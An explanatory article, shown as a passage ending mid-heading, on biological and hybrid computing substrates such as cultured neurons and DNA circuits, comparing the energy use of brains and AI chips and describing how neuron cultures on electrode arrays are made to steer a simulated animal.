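# Biological and hybrid computing substrates and the long-run course of AI

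## What a computing substrate is and how a new one could matter for AI

A computing substrate is the physical material in which a computation takes place. Nearly all artificial intelligence (AI) today runs on silicon chips, which hold billions of electronic switches. Since the 1990s some researchers, and lately a few companies, have tried to compute with biological matter instead, using living nerve cells or DNA and other molecules in solution. Others draw electricity from living cells, and that electricity could in principle power any kind of computer. AI's growing use of electricity is a new justification for all of this work.

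*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as computing if it has physical properties that represent the values of variables, and physical mechanisms that change those values by changing the properties. This criterion does not favour silicon over other materials, so a dish of cells can meet it too. The properties are discrete voltages in a digital chip, concentrations of particular strands in a DNA circuit, and mostly electrical pulses in neural tissue.

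A new computing material would not necessarily compute anything that silicon cannot. Ulmann and colleagues report that, under one standard mathematical model, analog machines that have to tolerate small amounts of noise can compute exactly what an ordinary digital computer can. In *Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues (2026) doubt that such formal models fit living networks at all, because those networks keep adapting, and they set the question aside. But nobody has shown a biological system computing something that is beyond a digital machine in principle. The case for biological substrates therefore has to rest on cost, energy, speed or growth.

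### Neurons, DNA and living power sources

Wetware is living cells, usually neurons, that serve as computing hardware. Researchers grow the neurons either as a neural culture, which is a layer of cells in a dish, or as a brain organoid, which is a small three-dimensional ball of neural tissue grown from stem cells. Either one sits on a microelectrode array, a chip with a grid of tiny electrodes that stimulate the neurons and record their signals. In the setup that Schottlender and colleagues describe, a conventional computer reads the signals, turns them into an action such as moving a robot, and converts the result into the next round of stimulation. Engineers call this a closed loop. Fine channels bring the cells nutrients and carry away their waste.

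DNA computing uses no living cells. Chemists design strands so that one strand pushes another off a shared partner, a reaction called strand displacement, and the released strand can then trigger the next reaction. The concentration of each strand carries the signal, and fluorescent markers reveal the answer. *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026) puts the theoretical storage density of such systems near 10<sup>19</sup> bits per cubic centimetre and notes that a complex chain of reactions takes minutes or hours to settle.

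The third family, biohybrid harvesters, combines living cells, or parts of them, with electrodes to produce electricity. These devices do not compute and can only add to the power supply, but they are relevant here because electricity is one of the things that could hold AI back.

All three differ from neuromorphic chips, though news coverage often confuses them. A neuromorphic chip is a silicon device with a design that borrows ideas from the brain, such as artificial neurons that stay silent most of the time and send brief pulses when they have something to transmit. IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi are well-known examples. The more recent *DarwinWafer* (2025) joins many small chips, each with 2.35 million artificial neurons and about 100 million connections, on a single silicon wafer. None of these devices contains anything alive, and they are made in the same kind of factory as other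 chips. *Computing inspired by the brain* (Brown and Varghese, 2026) presents organoids as the next step after neuromorphic processors. That is reasonable as a history of ideas, but it gives no reason to expect tissue to outperform the chips, and a good result for a neuromorphic chip is not evidence for wetware.

Research on computing with living cells and with molecules developed separately. Biologists first kept nerve fibres growing outside the body around 1910. The first microelectrode array, built in 1972, picked up signals from sheets of chick heart cells but could not isolate a single cell, according to *Interfacing Cultured Neurons to Microtransducers Arrays*. In the 1980s Jerome Pine and Guenter Gross built 32-electrode versions that worked with neurons. Molecular computing dates from 1994, when Leonard Adleman used DNA to solve a small route-finding problem. He ended his paper by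 imagining a general-purpose computer made of a single large molecule, according to *A mechanical Turing machine*. In the early 2000s Shahaf and Marom showed feedback-driven learning in cultured cortical neurons, and DeMarse and colleagues soon connected such cultures to an outside task. The experiments of the next two decades were mostly robotic. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues reported in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* that human and rodent neurons on an electrode array had improved at a simulated version of the video game Pong. In *Organoid intelligence (OI)*, Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues (2023) coined that term for a research programme that would use brain organoids as computers. Two companies, Cortical Labs and FinalSpark, now offer outside researchers access to living neurons over the internet.

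### What AI hardware does

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. To set these numbers during training, the hardware runs an example through the model, measures the error in the output, and works backwards to find how each parameter should change. Running the finished model, called inference, requires only the first of these steps. Both training and inference consist almost entirely of multiplying and adding.

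One such multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A language model needs about 2 FLOP per parameter to process one token (a word or piece of a word) at inference and about 6 for each token of training, a rule derived in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest named training run, at roughly 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

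Energy is measured in joules, and power, the rate of using energy, is measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second. NVIDIA's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, draws up to 700 watts. NVIDIA lists its top speed as 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that is with a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a model. Without the shortcut, the top speed is half that, about 2×10<sup>15</sup> operations per second.

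A model with 100 billion parameters takes 2×10<sup>11</sup> FLOP to write each token, which occupies an H100 at full speed for a ten-thousandth of a second and uses 0.07 joules. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so 0.14 joules is a better figure. Training the same model on 10 trillion tokens takes 6×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. This would take a single H100 about 95 years at full speed, and the data centre would use some 1,200 megawatt-hours. Real chips spend much of their time below top speed, so actual time and energy use are higher.

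Analysts often compare different AI chips by converting their computing capacity to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, which Epoch AI calculates from a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak rate of an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on chips' published specifications rather than measured performance, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy even for silicon. It is much harder to apply to living tissue, because neurons do not perform 8-bit multiplications. Any claim that a neural culture matches some number of chips therefore assumes a conversion rate between neural activity and arithmetic, whether or not that rate is stated.

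### Three ways a new substrate could change AI's course

The most direct effect of a new substrate would be more total computing power, which AI developers could use to do more research and training and to serve more users. If biological computers came from cell-culture plants instead of chip factories, they would add computing power without competing with silicon chips for production lines. They would be useful even if they were no more efficient than silicon, as long as someone could make enough of them at a tolerable price.

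A new substrate could also do the same work with less energy. Ulmann and colleagues, several of whom work for the analog computer company anabrid, argue that digital computers are close to physical limits on transistor density, speed and power consumption, and that demand from AI makes other approaches necessary. However, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that chip technology could still improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm. A further factor of about ten thousand would then remain before hardware reached the Landauer limit, the least energy that erasing one bit must dissipate at a given temperature. A new substrate would have most to offer in that second stretch, though it need not be biological. The value of the energy savings depends on what is scarce. If a data centre cannot get a larger grid connection, hardware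 that needs a tenth of the energy allows ten times the work, but if chips or money are the constraint, the same saving only lowers the electricity bill. Harvesters would instead supply more power.

The third possibility concerns the rate of growth. A takeoff is a period in which AI speeds up its own development, and the word can also mean the pace of that process. Davidson and colleagues divide the process into three feedback loops. AI can write better AI software, design better chips, and, together with robots, build more chip factories. The loops run at very different speeds because training a new model takes about three months, producing a large stock of a new chip takes many months, and building a factory takes years.

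A new substrate would have to enter through the second or third loop, so its timing matters. If software improvements alone can carry AI a long way on existing chips, which Davidson and colleagues consider about as likely as not, a takeoff could be well under way before any new kind of hardware left the laboratory. If software runs out of room early, the speed at which hardware can multiply becomes decisive, and biology is attractive because living things copy themselves. Davidson and colleagues point out that fruit flies can double their numbers, brains included, in days, a rate no chip factory comes close to.

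### Five tests for a candidate

A substrate can be useful without doing any of this. Fischer and colleagues conclude from their survey that no single substrate is best at everything, and they see a role for DNA circuits in jobs such as diagnosing disease directly in a sample of body fluid. Success there would not change the supply of computing for AI. To affect that supply, a substrate has to do well on five criteria at once.

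One measure of a computing substrate is useful work per joule for the whole machine. For a laboratory culture, the energy total should include incubation, pumps, fresh nutrients, electronics and the conventional computer that closes the loop, just as a data centre's total should include cooling. Advocates often start from the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, but Smirnova and colleagues, who make this comparison themselves, concede that the energy footprint of modern cell culture is very different from the energy consumption of a body. Useful work also needs careful definition, because a neuron that fires uses energy but may contribute nothing to the task.

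Parallelism only partly makes up for the slowness of biological computing. A neural pulse lasts around a millisecond, in which a modern processor completes several million clock cycles. Brains compensate by doing many things at once, and a drop of DNA solution does so on a far larger scale. This raises total output per second but does not shorten a chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. A language model typically writes its answer in such a chain, token by token. If each token took a DNA circuit one hour, a thousand-token answer would take six weeks.

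A new substrate has to be manufactured at the scale of the existing chip industry, which is itself growing. Davidson and colleagues note that NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every twelve months. Fischer and colleagues argue that silicon dominates because it is easy to make and program and has a mature industry around it, not because other materials are fundamentally incapable. This is only partly encouraging for the alternatives, since a newcomer has to build its own manufacturing skill to match what silicon has accumulated over decades. Wetware has barely started, and many research groups that would like to experiment with living neurons do not have the wet laboratory to keep them alive.

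Substrates also differ in how easily people can program them. A chip runs any software written for it. Davidson and colleagues observe that no equivalent code exists for a fruit fly's brain, so nobody can apply the large amount of neural activity in a billion flies to a chosen problem. Physical materials are also hard to train. The standard training method for AI models calculates how much each parameter contributed to an error, and Fischer and colleagues explain that there is no ready way to run that calculation backwards through a physical material. Reservoir computing avoids this problem by feeding inputs into a fixed, complex system and training only a simple software readout of its responses. It works with almost anything that has rich enough dynamics, including a bucket of water. But because nobody has tuned the inside of the system to the task, matching the accuracy of a fully trained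 network may take a much larger reservoir.

The last requirement, the ability to copy a trained system, gets less attention than energy use but may matter as much. An AI company trains a model once and then loads the same parameters onto as many chips as it likes. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, describes this as a kind of immortality, because the model survives the loss of any particular machine. Digital computers need precise fabrication and a lot of energy to make this possible. Hinton's alternative is low-power analog hardware that learns to exploit its own physical quirks. Its knowledge is mortal, because it fits only one device and is lost when that device fails. Neurons in a dish are an extreme case, since no two cultures grow the same connections.

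If each unit of hardware needed its own training, AI would be much more expensive, because training costs would grow with every unit added. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* finds that AI developers should spend comparable amounts of computing on training models and on running them, but that balance makes sense only because one training run serves every copy. Distillation, in which a new system learns to reproduce the outputs of an old one, is a partial remedy. It transfers the skill only approximately, and it has to happen while the old system is still alive.

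## How much energy brains and AI chips use for the same work

Biocomputing could cut AI's energy consumption by "1 million to 10 billion times," according to Agarwal (2025), in *Scientists want to build 'living' computers*, a National Geographic article that attributes the figure to research at Johns Hopkins University. The ends of this range match two ratios in the organoid intelligence paper by Smirnova and colleagues, many of whom work there. Both ratios compare a living human with a machine, and Smirnova and colleagues use them only to illustrate how efficient brains are, not to forecast how tissue in a dish would perform. Fred Jordan, a co-founder of FinalSpark, gave a lower number, telling Scientific American that the company's goal is AI that uses 100,000 times less energy.

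### Where the million and the ten billion come from

The figure of a million comes from comparing the brain with Frontier, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2022. Frontier performed about 1.1×10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, or roughly one exaFLOP, while drawing 21 megawatts. Smirnova and colleagues assume that a brain also performs about one exaFLOP per second, but on 20 watts. On that assumption, Frontier uses about a million times as much power for the same work. *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*, a blog post from the US standards agency NIST, also puts the brain at an exaFLOP per second on 20 watts. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* compares the brain with Frontier too, arguing that superintelligence would need more energy than civilisation can supply, but it concedes that FLOP may be the wrong measure for a nervous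 system.

Frontier is a poor stand-in for AI hardware. Its score comes from LINPACK, which solves large systems of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. AI models mostly use much shorter numbers, which take far less energy to multiply. Frontier performs about 5×10<sup>10</sup> operations per joule, while an H100 at its top 8-bit speed performs 2.8×10<sup>12</sup>, over 50 times as many. Replacing Frontier with H100s reduces the brain's efficiency advantage from a million times to just under 20,000, still assuming that the brain performs an exaFLOP.

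The ten-billion figure concerns learning and seems to be the product of two smaller ratios. A computer cluster that trains advanced models draws about a million watts and an adult human body about 100, a ratio of 10<sup>4</sup>. People also learn from far fewer examples, an advantage Smirnova and colleagues put at more than 10<sup>6</sup>. To learn to tell whether things are the same or different, humans need about ten examples, while ten million were still not enough for machines in 2018. Multiplying the two ratios gives 10<sup>10</sup>.

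The multiplication works only if a machine spends as long on each example as a person does, as Smirnova and colleagues state. Their main example, AlphaGo, doesn't meet this condition. AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go, trained on 160,000 games in four weeks, or about 15 seconds per game. By their calculation, a person playing five hours a day would need more than 175 years to play that many, or about two hours per game. The training took about 4×10<sup>10</sup> joules, roughly what an active adult's body uses in ten years. A human professional also needs about ten years of serious study, so in this example the machine and the person use similar amounts of energy. If only the brain's fifth of the body's energy counts, AlphaGo used about five times as much as the player.

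### The physical minimum and the brain's energy budget

The Landauer limit applies to every substrate. To erase a bit, a device has to force its memory into one standard state, whichever of two states it was in before. The device loses the distinction between the two, and the laws of thermodynamics require it to release some heat in exchange. The smallest possible amount is:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the limit is 3.0×10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit. At room temperature it is about 3% lower. Yanagida, Fujita and Iwaki (2025) explain in *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing* that measuring and storing a bit can in principle use no energy, so only erasing a bit has an unavoidable minimum. They put ordinary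 silicon logic at about 10<sup>−15</sup> joules per bit operation, five to six orders of magnitude above the limit.

Twenty watts could power at most 7×10<sup>21</sup> erasures per second in a brain, but much of that power never goes into signaling. Cells run on ATP, a molecule the brain makes almost entirely from glucose. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (Tonielli, Lupo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 8.9 watts escape as heat and only 6.2 watts reach the cells as ATP.

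*The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) reviews how the brain uses this ATP. Grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and local circuits, uses about 70% of its energy for signalling, including 49% for transmission across synapses and 9% for electrical pulses. Another 20% maintains the voltage across each neuron's membrane, which the cell needs to fire, and 11% goes to general housekeeping. White matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, uses 82% of its energy for upkeep.

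Concentrating on a task raises the brain's energy use by only about 5% over rest. Background activity uses the rest, and neuroscientists interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) believe that much of this activity regulates the body and predicts what will happen next. This makes any comparison with a chip difficult, because a brain does a great deal of work that language models don't have to do, and nobody can turn that work off to measure the rest separately.

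### Energy per synaptic operation

One way to compare brains and AI chips is by the energy each uses for its smallest steps. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, treats one signal crossing one synapse as the counterpart of one multiplication in an artificial network. The human brain has between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and its neurons fire 0.7 times per second on average. Each pulse reaches all of a neuron's outgoing synapses, so the brain performs between 7×10<sup>13</sup> and 7×10<sup>14</sup> synaptic operations per second. At 20 watts, that is 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule.

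Each operation therefore takes between 3×10<sup>−14</sup> and 3×10<sup>−13</sup> joules, about 10<sup>7</sup> to 10<sup>8</sup> times the Landauer limit for one bit. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) estimates the same quantity from chemistry. A synaptic transmission uses about 10<sup>5</sup> ATP molecules at 10<sup>−19</sup> joules each, or 10<sup>−14</sup> joules in total. This is a little below Olin-Ammentorp's range, as expected, because it leaves out the energy needed to maintain the cell.

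*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) reaches a very different result, putting the energy used by the brain's computing and communication only 1.26 times above the Landauer limit. It assumes the brain performs 6×10<sup>18</sup> operations per second and erases 128 bits in each, as if neurons did arithmetic on pairs of 64-bit numbers. The 128-bit figure is hard to defend, because the strength of a synapse holds only about 4.7 bits according to the estimate Olin-Ammentorp uses.

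The firing rate is a weaker point in Olin-Ammentorp's own calculation. Quanta Magazine gives an average of 4 pulses per second, nearly six times the rate used there. That looks too high for the whole brain, because *Energetics of the brain and AI* calculates that any rate above 3.1 would take more energy than the brain normally uses. Quanta Magazine also reports that a pulse reaching a synapse triggers the release of chemical signals only 20% of the time. If only successful transmissions count, 4 pulses per second become 0.8, and the result hardly changes. The number of synapses is a larger source of uncertainty, since it alone accounts for the tenfold width of the range.

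Olin-Ammentorp compares the brain with 170 AI accelerators. Most perform fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, although some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or exceed that figure. The H100 comes close, with 2.8 trillion at top speed. But chip makers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, and a synaptic event corresponds more naturally to the pair. If each pair counts as one operation, the H100 performs 1.4 trillion per joule, and the brain is 2.5 to 25 times as efficient. Doubling the H100's energy to cover the rest of the data centre makes the brain 5 to 50 times as efficient. Olin-Ammentorp expects continued progress in chips to narrow the gap, and perhaps to close it within a decade.

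### How many FLOP match a brain

Equating one synaptic event with one multiplication is a convenient simplification that Olin-Ammentorp calls reductive. A synapse responds to its recent history and to the chemicals around it, and the branches of a neuron combine incoming signals in complicated ways. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of thousands because nobody knows how much of this detail matters for thinking.

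The most thorough treatment is Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

- The mechanistic method estimates the FLOP needed to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to reproduce what it does.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job software can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole.
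- The limit method uses the brain's energy supply and the Landauer limit to set an upper bound.
- The communication method works from how much information moves around the brain, and Carlsmith discusses it only briefly.

Carlsmith finds mechanistic estimates from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second plausible. Most of that spread comes from simple choices, such as how many FLOP to assign to each synaptic event. Using Olin-Ammentorp's figures for synaptic events, the total is roughly 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second at one FLOP per event and can reach 7×10<sup>16</sup> at a hundred. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is necessary below 10%.

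These figures describe computing power that would be enough for a computer to do the brain's work. Carlsmith says explicitly that they don't count operations inside the head, and that no single number is uniquely equivalent to the brain. This undermines the comparison with Frontier, whose exaFLOP is a measured score on a particular test. A person doing the same test by hand would struggle to complete one operation per second. Simulations can mislead in the opposite direction, because imitating neurons in detail takes much more computation than doing the job they do, just as simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes more than adding two numbers. Smirnova and colleagues mention a supercomputer that in 2013 needed 40 minutes to model one second of activity in 1% of a brain.

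The answer depends on which estimate is used. The table shows how much more energy each machine would use than a 20-watt brain if it needed the number of FLOP in the first column. The figures assume the speeds given above, and the H100 figures exclude energy used by the rest of the data centre.

| FLOP per second needed to match a brain | Frontier's energy use relative to the brain | H100s' energy use relative to the brain |
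|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 10 times | 0.2 times |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 1,000 times | 18 times |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 100,000 times | 1,800 times |
| 10<sup>18</sup>, as Smirnova and colleagues assume | 1,000,000 times | 18,000 times |

The chip is already more efficient than the brain if Carlsmith's low figure is right. At 10<sup>15</sup>, the brain's advantage is about the same as in the synaptic comparison, because both calculations use similar counts of synapses and pulses.

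### Energy per word

Olin-Ammentorp's other comparison is of energy used per word of output, regardless of how the brain or chip produces it. People converse at about 200 words per minute, or one word every 0.3 seconds. A 20-watt brain uses 6 joules in that time. Olin-Ammentorp took public benchmarks of 12 language models on recent NVIDIA chips and assumed two tokens per word. The models used distinctly less energy per word than the brain.

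Other estimates are less favourable to the machines. The lowest, from *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), is calculated for a model with 120 billion parameters. *Position* (2026) collects measurements for models of about 65 billion parameters. These measurements vary threefold depending on how far engineers compress the model or its working memory and how many requests the chip handles together. *Harnessing MPI mutations for AI error detection* (2026) cites an estimate of 0.42 watt-hours for a short query that produces 300 tokens of output from OpenAI's GPT-4o. NVIDIA states in its marketing that a one-megawatt facility with Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, produces 180,000 tokens per second. It also states that the newer Blackwell generation produces ten times as many with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token.

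| Speaker or model | Joules per token | Joules per word |
|---|---|---|
| 120-billion-parameter model, calculated (*From Tokens to Watt-hours*) | 0.37 | 0.7 |
| Blackwell chips, mixture-of-experts model (NVIDIA) | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 65-billion-parameter class, compressed working memory, 24 requests at once (*Position*) | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Human conversation, brain only (Olin-Ammentorp) | n/a | 6 |
| 65-billion-parameter class, uncompressed, 8 requests at once (*Position*) | 3.5 | 7 |
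| GPT-4o, short query (*Harnessing MPI mutations for AI error detection*) | 5 | 10 |
| Hopper chips (NVIDIA) | 5.6 | 11 |

The rows cover different models and do not all include the same equipment. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) found that going from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters raised the energy per token only 7.3 times, and that mixture-of-experts models used a third to half as much energy as conventional models of similar quality. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) found that the type of task alone could change energy use up to 25-fold. Benchmarks also tend to make chips look more efficient than they are in practice. Uptime Intelligence's *Interactive AI token energy and carbon tool* (2026) notes that published figures often assume busy, highly optimised hardware, whereas many real installations stand idle for long periods.

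The human figure depends just as much on what is counted. Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole brain's energy use during a conversation, arguing that seeing, hearing and keeping the body stable are necessary too. Counting only the additional 5% that the brain uses for a demanding task, a word would take about 0.3 joules, less than any of the models use. Counting the whole body, since no brain works without one, a word would take 30 joules. Counting the whole brain is the most consistent choice, because a chip's total also includes power that does no useful arithmetic.

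The amount of work behind a word also varies. Someone writing a careful report at 20 words per minute uses 60 joules of brain energy per word, and a model that reasons at length before answering generates many tokens that the user never sees. Whole answers are a better unit. IntuitionLabs, an AI vendor, quotes Microsoft Research figures of 0.31 watt-hours for a typical chatbot exchange and 3.91 watt-hours for a query that involves extended reasoning. A brain uses the same amounts of energy in 56 seconds and 12 minutes. The machine uses less energy if the question would take a competent person longer than that, as many professional tasks would.

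### Batching and memory

Olin-Ammentorp does not conclude that brains have lost their advantage, because the models achieve these figures only under favourable conditions. A model's weights are stored in memory chips beside the processor, and in a conventional model the processor has to read all of them to produce each token, which takes a lot of energy. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of 20 femtojoules (2×10<sup>−14</sup> joules) for adding two 32-bit numbers and about 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much. The addition uses slightly less energy than a synaptic operation in the brain.

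Take a model with 10 billion 8-bit parameters on an H100. Its weights fill 10 gigabytes, and the chip needs about 3 milliseconds to read them, which at full power uses 2 joules. The arithmetic for one token needs only 0.007 joules. To avoid wasting the read, the chip applies each weight to many users' requests at once, a practice called batching. Olin-Ammentorp describes the effect with a simple formula:

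E(b) = m + k/b

E is the energy per token, b is the number of requests in the batch, m is the energy each request needs for itself, and k is the energy of reading the weights once. If the batch has only one request, all of k counts toward that request. In the example, about 300 requests could share one read before the arithmetic took longer than reading the weights. Larger batches make each user wait longer for the next token, so operators have to trade efficiency against speed.

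A brain doesn't need batching, because each synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it, so the weights never move. Pulses still have to travel, and Yanagida and colleagues note that most of the brain's energy goes on communication between neurons. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) therefore overstate the benefit when they write in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, their case for learning from the brain, that storing and applying weights in the same place eliminates the energy needed to transport data. Even so, a brain can answer a single question promptly at its normal efficiency, which current AI chips cannot do.

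This advantage matters most for robots and other machines that work alone and must react quickly. It matters much less in a data centre, where thousands of users supply full batches, or to an AI developer that runs many copies of one model in parallel. These settings account for most of AI's energy demand. A brain could not benefit from batching in them, because it cannot hold 300 separate conversations at once.

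Brains also store far more than any chip. At 4.7 bits per synapse, a brain would hold 59 to 590 terabytes, 200 to 2,000 times the capacity of the largest accelerator in Olin-Ammentorp's survey. Smirnova and colleagues give a higher figure, 2,500 terabytes. AI may not need this much. A model with a trillion 8-bit parameters occupies one terabyte, so language models already do a good deal of human work with a small fraction of a brain's storage.

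Engineers can copy the brain's layout without using cells. Some chips already keep weights in local memory next to the arithmetic units, although even wafer-sized versions may need external memory for large models. Zador and colleagues want to go further, with processors and memory stacked in three dimensions and circuits that use power only when a signal arrives. Their long-term goal is a machine that matches today's large clusters on less than a kilowatt. They say this would require all of these changes together with algorithms designed for efficiency and neuromorphic chips made at production scale. If engineers can build such a machine, the brain's efficiency is at least as strong an argument for better silicon as for wetware.

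### The energy cost of learning

Brains have their clearest energy advantage in training. Zador and colleagues estimate that training a frontier language model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies the human body's 100 watts by 25 years, roughly a generation, and finds that growing up takes about as much energy as training a model with only 10 billion parameters. The calculation includes the whole body because the body gathers the experience from which the brain learns.

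The product is 22 megawatt-hours. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, H100s running at full speed could train a 10-billion-parameter model on nearly 2 trillion tokens with the same energy, including what the data centre uses, so the comparison is of the right order of magnitude. The brain alone, at 20 watts, would use 4.4 megawatt-hours in 25 years. A frontier training run therefore uses as much energy as 2,300 people do by the age of 25, or as much as 11,000 people's brains do. This gap is large, but around a million times smaller than the ten billion in the National Geographic article.

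Part of the gap arises because models train on far more words than a person hears. Someone spoken to at 200 words per minute for 16 hours a day would hear about 1.8 billion words in 25 years, far more than anyone actually hears, while large models train on trillions. People learn much more from each sentence, but they also learn from sight, touch and trying things out, which the word count excludes.

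Humans also start with some structure in place. Zador and colleagues point out that the genome specifies brain areas and an overall pattern of connections, which evolved through countless trials, while engineers usually start a model from random numbers. It is fairer to compare a person learning a new skill with a model that already has general training. *Harnessing MPI mutations for AI error detection* describes a small network trained to find programming errors, using the output of an existing language model as its input. Training took at most 24.4 watt-hours, about what a brain uses in an hour and a quarter.

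Copying a trained model also spreads its training energy across all the copies. If a developer runs a million copies of a model that took 50 gigawatt-hours to train, each copy's share is 50 kilowatt-hours, the energy a human body uses in three weeks. Learning with little energy therefore matters much less for a model that is trained once and copied than for people, who each have to go through the full 25 years.

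The difference in energy use matters more when a system must keep learning. Zador and colleagues note that a doctor improves with every patient, while most AI models stop changing when training ends. Developers compensate by giving models access to documents or longer working memories, but this doesn't change what the model has learned. The brain updates only the connections involved in an experience, using almost no extra energy. According to Olin-Ammentorp, nobody has found a way to update large language models as selectively and efficiently.

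Living neurons in a dish might share this ability, but they would not start with the brain's other advantages. Agarwal notes that the cells in today's biological computers resemble fetal tissue and lack the organised structure of a mature brain. The 20 watts and the 25 years both describe a complete brain in a complete body, and a culture has to learn without either.

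## How living neurons on a chip are made to compute

A culture of neurons has to be connected to a task before it can do anything useful, and most of the engineering goes into that connection. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) give a complete example in *Embodied Neurocomputation*. Their team, from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, used cultures of human neurons to steer a simulated animal around a six-by-six grid in search of food. At each step the animal senses whether food smells strongest to its left, straight ahead, or to its right or behind it, and can then turn left, turn right or move forward.

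### Growing the culture

The neurons start as induced pluripotent stem cells, which biologists make by resetting adult cells, such as skin cells, so that they can become almost any tissue. Zhou and colleagues used chemicals that block certain growth signals to turn these stem cells into neurons of the cerebral cortex. A separate method produced neurons of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. The team froze the young neurons after 30 or 40 days and stored them in liquid nitrogen until a new culture was needed.

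Neurons do not stick well to a bare chip, so the team coated each microelectrode array with a polymer and with laminin, a protein that cells attach to in the body. They then placed about 200,000 thawed neurons over the 60 electrodes in a five-microlitre drop. Some cultures also had a bed of astrocytes, cells that support neurons in the brain. A week later, the team applied a drug for one day, which stopped any cells that were still dividing. The cultures matured for 60 days at body temperature while staff replaced half of the nutrient fluid three times a week. The whole process takes about 90 days.

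Over the following weeks, the neurons form connections and begin to fire on their own. How long this takes depends on the species and how the neurons are grown. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* reports synchronised bursts after 14 days in mouse neurons, but only after 73 days in human neurons grown with a conventional method. In the same study, human neurons made directly from stem cells by switching on a single gene became active within 14 to 24 days.

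### One step of the computation

The computer first converts the smell reading into a rate of electrical pulses. If x is −1 for left, 0 for ahead and 1 for right or behind, the rate is:

F = L + (H − L)(x + 1)/2

L and H are the lowest and highest rates allowed. If L is 4 pulses per second and H is 40, left becomes 4, ahead becomes 22 and right becomes 40. The electrodes in a group at the centre of the chip all deliver pulses at this rate. Each pulse is a current of about 2.5 millionths of an ampere that flows briefly one way and then the other, so no charge builds up in the tissue.

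The pulses make nearby neurons fire, and the activity spreads through the culture. Other electrodes record the voltage around them, and software searches the recordings for spikes, the sharp changes that occur when a neuron fires. The threshold for counting a spike has to adjust to the background noise. FinalSpark's software sets it at six times the typical noise level (Jordan, Kutter and colleagues, 2024, *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing*). The software estimates that level by taking the median over 101 short stretches of recording, so that spikes do not inflate the estimate.

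Zhou and colleagues assign a separate region of the chip to each of the three actions. The software counts the spikes in each region, compares the count with that region's recent spontaneous activity, and carries out the action for the region with the largest relative increase. Without this comparison, the region with the most active cells would be chosen nearly every time. In the configurations that worked best, this part of each move takes two to four seconds. Feedback stimulation then lasts twice as long, so each move takes 6 to 12 seconds.

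### The same step as an equation

Zhou and colleagues write the computation as three functions, each applied to the result of the one before:

y = d(b(e(x)))

The encoder, e, turns the input x into a table of ones and zeros with a row for each electrode and a column for each moment. A one means a pulse. The tissue, b, turns this table into a table of voltages. The decoder, d, finds the spikes in the voltages and reduces them to an output y, here one of the three moves.

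The encoder and decoder are ordinary software, and their settings stay fixed during a run. The tissue has settings too, which Zhou and colleagues call θ. They stand for everything that affects its response, including the strength of every synapse. Nobody can read θ or set it directly. After each step it changes to a new value:

θ′ = g(r(score), θ)

The function r converts the score into feedback stimulation, and g describes how the tissue adapts, which no one has worked out. The tissue also changes in response to its own activity and sometimes for no apparent reason, so the same input may produce a different output later even without feedback.

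The main difference between living and artificial networks is that engineers can change any weight in an artificial one. Jordan and colleagues point out that nobody can adjust a living network's connections one at a time, and that its function is unknown and keeps shifting. An experimenter can only stimulate the tissue and see how it changes.

### Why encoding is the hard step

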